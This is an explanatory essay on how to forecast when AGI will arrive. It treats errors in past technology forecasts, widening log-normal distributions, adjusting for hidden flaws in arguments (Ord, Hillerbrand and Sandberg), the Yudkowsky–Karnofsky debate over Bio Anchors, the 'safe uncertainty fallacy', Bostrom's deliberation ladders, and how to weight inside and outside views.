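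Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were still useful even though their price histories include several clear changes of slope, which affected the measured errors. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

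There is also little data on forecasts over the time spans that matter for AI. Few of the price histories are long enough to test a 30-year forecast, so the error estimates in the table depend on the pattern from shorter forecasts continuing over longer periods.

### From a trend to a first-time event

Forecasts spanning decades have done best with quantities that combine many small changes and are measured consistently, such as population and the cost of transistors. Moravec's accurate projection of supercomputer power is another example. Forecasts of when a particular invention would arrive have done much worse. Political specialists could tell which countries were more likely to build nuclear weapons, but this doesn't show that they could predict something without recent precedent.

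In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the nuclear specialists in 1997 gave a 5% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. A nuclear war in those ten years would have reversed the ranking, despite the specialists' skill at predicting which countries would get the weapons. AGI forecasters will also be scored on a single outcome.

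The record of other technologies gives a reasonable first estimate of the error in the inputs to an AI forecast, such as the price of computing. Measures of what AI can do have shorter histories, and some have changed as researchers revised their tests. INET Oxford, which produced much of this research on trends, plans to study how quickly AI improves and spreads.

But a forecast of AGI also needs a threshold, the level a trend must reach before AGI is possible, and price histories contain no information about it. Suppose the price of computing falls 39% a year, as the price of transistors did, and the forecaster's estimate of the computation AGI needs is typically wrong by a factor of 1,000. An error of that size shifts the forecast date by about 14 years. Combined with the eight-year error in the trend, and assuming the two are independent, the typical error in the date is √(14² + 8²),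 or about 16 years, and it would still be 14 years if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly.

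## How doubt about unknown flaws should change a forecast

Past errors show roughly how far off a date may be, but not whether it is too early or too late. In her 2021 question session, Cotra noted that general uncertainty makes very early dates more likely, while the bad record of people who predict imminent change makes them less likely. A forecaster who accepts both points still has to assign a probability to the next ten years.

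### Widening a forecast without moving its middle

Suppose the wait for AGI follows a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The wait is then as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice the median. Let the median be 30 years, and let σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm, measure the spread. The chance of arrival within t years is

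Φ(ln(t ÷ 30) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For ten years, the logarithm is −1.10. Dividing it by a spread of 0.6 gives −1.83 and a chance of about 3%. With a spread of 1.0, the chance is 14%.

| | Spread of 0.6 | Spread of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 3% | 14% |
| Chance of a wait beyond 100 years | 2% | 11% |
| Most likely wait | 21 years | 11 years |
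| Average wait | 36 years | 49 years |

Extra doubt moves the most likely date for AGI ten years closer and the average date 13 years further away. Someone who says that uncertainty simply makes AGI nearer or more distant is therefore considering only part of the distribution.

Englander suggested spreading the probability out and also moving some of it later. With a spread of 1.0, the median has to move from 30 years to about 62 to bring the chance of a wait under ten years back down to 3%. The chance of a wait beyond 100 years is then 32%. That is a strong claim about the next century, and a forecaster needs some reason for it beyond not wanting to sound rash.

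The bad record of bold predictions is one possible reason, but a weaker one than it looks. Zvi's *Rock is Strong*, a response to an essay by Scott Alexander, describes a security guard in a building that almost never gets robbed. The noises he hears are almost always the wind, so he could stop checking and still be right nearly every time. If AGI arrives in 2036, someone who has said every year since 1956 that it is more than ten years away will have been right 70 times and wrong ten times, all in the final decade, when the answer mattered most. The record shows that bold predictions were unlikely to be right in a typical year, but we can't tell from it whether the present year is typical.

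Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity, argues in *Broad Timelines* that forecasters should spread probability over a broad range of years because so many experts continue to disagree. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but he told interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

A broad distribution affects plans only if people prepare for the early dates in it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complains that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 does not excuse a median 30 years away. He compares the concession to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship granting a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as a few passengers may be starting to listen to someone yelling at them to get to the lifeboats. The comparison assumes the ship is visibly sinking, which was the point in dispute. But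 he is right that an organisation can publish a wide range and still act as though the median were certain.

### When the argument itself may be unsound

A forecaster can also treat a hidden flaw as a separate possibility with its own probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for disasters, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if its argument is sound. Writing X for the event and A for a sound argument, the full chance is

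P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that one in a thousand arguments of this apparent quality has a serious flaw, and that a flaw in this one would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. A physicist quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any calculation.

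One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in around 88% of them, which is a concern for AI forecasters because they often work in spreadsheets.

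Suppose a model gives an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and a forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound. The forecaster also needs a fallback probability to use if the model is unsound.

| Fallback | Calculation | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 8 | 15% |
| 18% | 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 18 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 30 | 22% |

The fallback estimate determines whether the forecast moves up or down, and the amount of doubt affects only how far it moves. Cutting the trust from 70% to 40% doubles the shift, giving a forecast of 12% with the lowest fallback and 25% with the highest.

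Ord and colleagues agreed with the objection that, in general, doubt could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. Their own conclusion held because almost any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion. Similarly, doubt lowers an estimate close to certainty because almost any fallback is lower. A forecast of 18% is near neither end, so the direction of the change depends on the fallback, and the forecaster has to argue for one.

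The 8% in the table is Davidson's estimate from his semi-informative priors. It is a natural fallback because it relies on few assumptions about AI. But it draws partly on the same figures for brains and evolution as Bio Anchors, so if Bio Anchors is the model you distrust, the fallback may share some of its flaws. The 30% might suit someone who thinks such models usually fail by overlooking methods that need less compute.

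A model's omissions can bias its forecast in one direction, even when nobody knows what they are. For example, a model that omits a source of energy will predict too small an explosion. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. The designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

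Bio Anchors left out factors that would push its forecast in opposite directions. In a passage that Karnofsky reprints in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance that transformative AI would arrive by about 2025, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even after developers could afford the computation. She expected it to underestimate the chance of arrival by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. On her account, correcting for unknown flaws should lower the model's probability for the earlier date and raise it for the later one.

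The trust level is easier to estimate in parts. Ord and colleagues divide a sound argument into an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that more computation produces more capable AI. If a forecaster is 90% sure of the theory, 80% sure of the model given the theory, and 97% sure of the arithmetic, the trust level is the product, about 70%. Doubt about the 70% itself needn't lead to endless corrections, because if the true figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the average is still 70% and the result stays the same for a given fallback.

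A second argument helps if it can fail independently of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 9%. AI forecasts often share data and assumptions, so the chance that two of them are both unsound is probably well above 9%.

### Yudkowsky on humility

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky invents a character called Humbali, who keeps asking forecasters what happens if they are wrong. Humbali wants anyone who is unsure to centre their distribution on the best-known estimate. He starts with Moravec's 2010, and as each estimate fails he moves to the next, first a date based on the 10⁴³ operations that evolution supposedly used and then Cotra's 2050. He says an unknown error is equally likely in either direction, so doubt should widen the distribution without moving its centre.

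Humbali doubts the estimate but still falls back on it. This is the middle row of the table above, where no amount of doubt changes the answer. Yudkowsky replies that an estimate belongs at the centre only if the reasoning behind it is relevant to the question. He argues that evolution needed 10⁴³ operations because it worked without any understanding of how to design a mind. Researchers' understanding grows, so the figure was predictably too high, even for someone who couldn't name the more efficient method that would replace evolution's.

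Humbali then argues from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each year until then than Cotra does, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that someone less sure of their view should move towards higher entropy and therefore later dates. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away, based on humans having gone at least that long without building AGI. Its entropy is very high, but it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali calls overconfident.

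The argument has another weakness, because which of two forecasts is more uncertain can depend on the scale. Suppose one log-normal forecast has a median of 30 years and a spread of 0.6, and another has a median of 15 years and a spread of 1.0. The first has higher entropy when the wait is measured in years, but the second does when the wait is measured on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster told to move towards the more uncertain view could therefore move either later or earlier.

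Yudkowsky's explanation of which doubts deserve attention is harder to defend. He finds it plausible that slow changes inside nerve cells add to the brain's computation, but not that the brain is nearly as efficient as a thinking machine can be. Asked how he can tell, he cites his experience of being wrong and studying other people's mistakes. Experience can improve such judgments, but other people can't check them, and the same experience led him to expect GPT systems to stop improving much sooner than they did.

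The best reply in the dialogue comes from the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy, who argues that if Moravec had used Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1988, he would have concluded that his estimate of the computation required was too high, and so that AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this criticism some weight. He answers that Moravec should have treated his figure as nearly irrelevant to the date, which leaves "I don't know". But nobody can put "I don't know" into the formula as a fallback. Yudkowsky accepts that people's plans imply probabilities whether or not they state them, and he expects those probabilities to be poor.

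Karnofsky's reply offers a fallback, which is to move the forecast later. He and Cotra did this because they thought that claims of extraordinary change carry a burden of proof. He also conceded that Bio Anchors gives people who expect AGI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds. His main objection to them was that they lacked strong arguments of their own. He and the critic he was answering therefore disagreed about what to believe when the arguments are weak, which Cotra's model could not settle.

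Humbali's last suggestion is to move towards the opinions of other credible people, and Yudkowsky asks which people. In a comment on his later post, Ord reported that eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their own distributions in 2017. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Someone who deferred to that group would have had a median 16 years earlier than someone who deferred to Cotra's report. But averaging opinions did improve accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so the difficulty of choosing a group is a reason to include several groups rather than none.

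Yudkowsky does move his own dates a little later on general grounds, because events have tended to come more slowly than he expected. Unlike Humbali, he can justify the direction of the adjustment because he has a record of his own errors.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander named a different misuse of doubt, which is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about whether AI might destroy humanity, but he says people had long reasoned the same way about when AI would arrive. They assumed it was far off because they had no idea when it would come.

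Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw their effects, and that nobody can foresee AI's. Alexander looked for a stronger version of this argument. One version is that inventions have a very low base rate of killing everyone. He replied that roughly a dozen more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Another is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander responded with the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might want to trade, study people or convert them. Thinking of more harmless motives can make an attack look less likely, but the number of motives listed doesn't determine how likely each one is.

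His own rule, that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance, has the same defect. A person who knows nothing about AGI can't give 50% each to arrival before 2036, between 2036 and 2066, and after 2066, because those probabilities add up to 150%. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as it does with the starship.

Cowen also argued that people who keep debating the future will tend to become more pessimistic whatever the truth is, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that let a society carry on. Alexander quotes this argument but doesn't really answer it. A similar bias could affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a route to AGI makes a clear story, while the delays along the way are numerous and dull, as Kahneman's curriculum team discovered. If the search for arguments is biased, the arguments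 found so far are a biased sample, and a forecaster has a reason to correct for that. But this reason depends on a specific bias, and someone would have to show that it exists and how large it is.

In 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accused many critics of Bio Anchors of the same fallacy. They had noticed that the model could be wrong and kept believing that AGI was far away, but the model turned out to be wrong in the other direction. His example is fair, but one case can't show which way models usually err. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its own model in December 2025, its forecast date for full automation of coding moved later. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord includes the related mistake of treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

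### Considerations that nobody has found

So far the doubt has been about flaws in an argument that people can examine. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) discusses a more unsettling kind of doubt. He imagines a hiker who carefully works out a route and how much water to carry, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which means the earlier calculations had nothing to do with where north was.

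Bostrom found that such discoveries can come in a series, each reversing the last, which he calls a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines at a molecular scale.

| Consideration | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| It could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy | Fund it |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make terrible weapons | Don't fund it |
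| If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it | Fund it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, and more money leaves less time to prepare | Don't fund it |
| People will prepare only once a big project starts, and a project that starts early takes longer | Fund it now |
| Superintelligence could remove the danger if it came first | Oppose funding |
| Opposition would antagonise scientists and achieve little | Work with them |

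He saw no reason to think the most recent step would be the final one. Brain-based forecasts have followed a similar pattern. Moravec's comparison of computers with brains made human-level AI look fairly near, the cost of training made it look further away, and faster algorithmic progress made it look closer again.

A simple calculation shows how much damage a few undiscovered reversals can do. Suppose the number still to be found is random, with an average of λ (lambda), and that each reverses the conclusion completely. The present conclusion survives if the number is even. If the reversals follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chance of this is

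(1 + e^(−2λ)) ÷ 2

The conclusion has a 91% chance of surviving if an average of 0.1 reversals are still to come, but only a 57% chance, hardly better than a coin toss, if the average is one. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether this average, λ, is well below one.

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Two teams could estimate the number of serious flaws in a forecast the same way. If each team finds ten flaws and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20. The teams have found 15 different flaws, so about five remain. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 50, with 32 still to find.

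This method works only if the teams search independently and every flaw is about equally easy to find. AI forecasters read one another's work, so their findings overlap more and the estimate of remaining flaws is too low. Some flaws are also impossible for any team to find with current knowledge. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Radioactive decay, which produces additional heat, was still unknown, so a second team of Victorian physicists would have missed it too. The method can therefore suggest a minimum number of remaining flaws, but not a maximum.

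Bostrom gives reasons to expect more discoveries in some subjects than in others. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, so few such surprises remain there. Questions about the distant future, including when AGI will arrive, have had no such testing, and researchers have only recently developed some of the tools for studying them. He advises changing plans less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another may reverse it, and avoiding irreversible steps. This advice doesn't require a value for λ, but it affects how quickly people should act on a forecast more than what date the forecast should give.

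### Choosing weights

Forecasters often deal with unknown flaws by averaging several views. One amateur spent about 40 hours on a forecast of transformative AI and published every step. For the final forecast, the amateur gave 20% weight to an inside view adjusted for likely biases, 40% to an outside view adjusted in the same way, and 40% to the unadjusted outside view. This produced a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100.

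The adjustments delayed the inside-view forecast by three years and raised its probabilities by a tenth. They delayed the outside-view forecast by seven years. The forecaster chose the size of these adjustments by gut feeling. Because this felt more like inside-view reasoning, they left half of the outside view unadjusted, which roughly halved the correction.

The outside view gave 20% of its weight to Cotra's model, 50% to two versions of Davidson's semi-informative priors, and 10% each to expert surveys, people who expected AI soon, and people who expected it late. Cotra's model counted as an outside view because someone other than the forecaster built it. The two versions of Davidson's method made up 40% of the whole forecast, twice the share of the forecaster's inside view.

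The forecaster called the balance between the two views fairly arbitrary, but equal weights would have lowered the final figure from 37% to about 31%. The inside view gave about a 20% chance by 2100, so the outside view must have given a little over 40%. Much of the gap came from one judgment, a 57% chance that AGI would not transform the world. One reader found that figure very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch. Other readers asked why the forecaster deferred to other people about dates but not about this judgment.

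Two arguments could justify giving the inside view a weight of 20%. Kahneman and Tversky's rule for combining a personal estimate with a class average gives the personal estimate a weight of 0.2 if the forecaster can pick the larger of two outcomes 60% of the time. Statistical theory gives the same weight if the two estimates have unrelated errors and the inside view's typical error is twice the outside view's. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the average squared errors, so the inside view gets 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. But nobody has measured how often forecasters pick the larger outcome or how the two errors compare for AGI forecasts, and the errors here were related because the forecaster also used a version of Cotra's model in the inside view.

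Forecasters can use nearer events to test the weights they give to different views. Suppose a forecaster gives an inside view 20% of the weight and an outside view 80%, and then something happens that had a 25% chance under the inside view and a 10% chance under the outside view. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.05 and 0.08, so the inside view's share rises to 38%. A second, unrelated surprise with the same probabilities would raise it to 61%. The forecaster has to judge whether the second surprise is unrelated. The four AI results that surprised the tournament's forecasters, for instance, had a common cause, so counting them as separate tests would shift the weights much too far.
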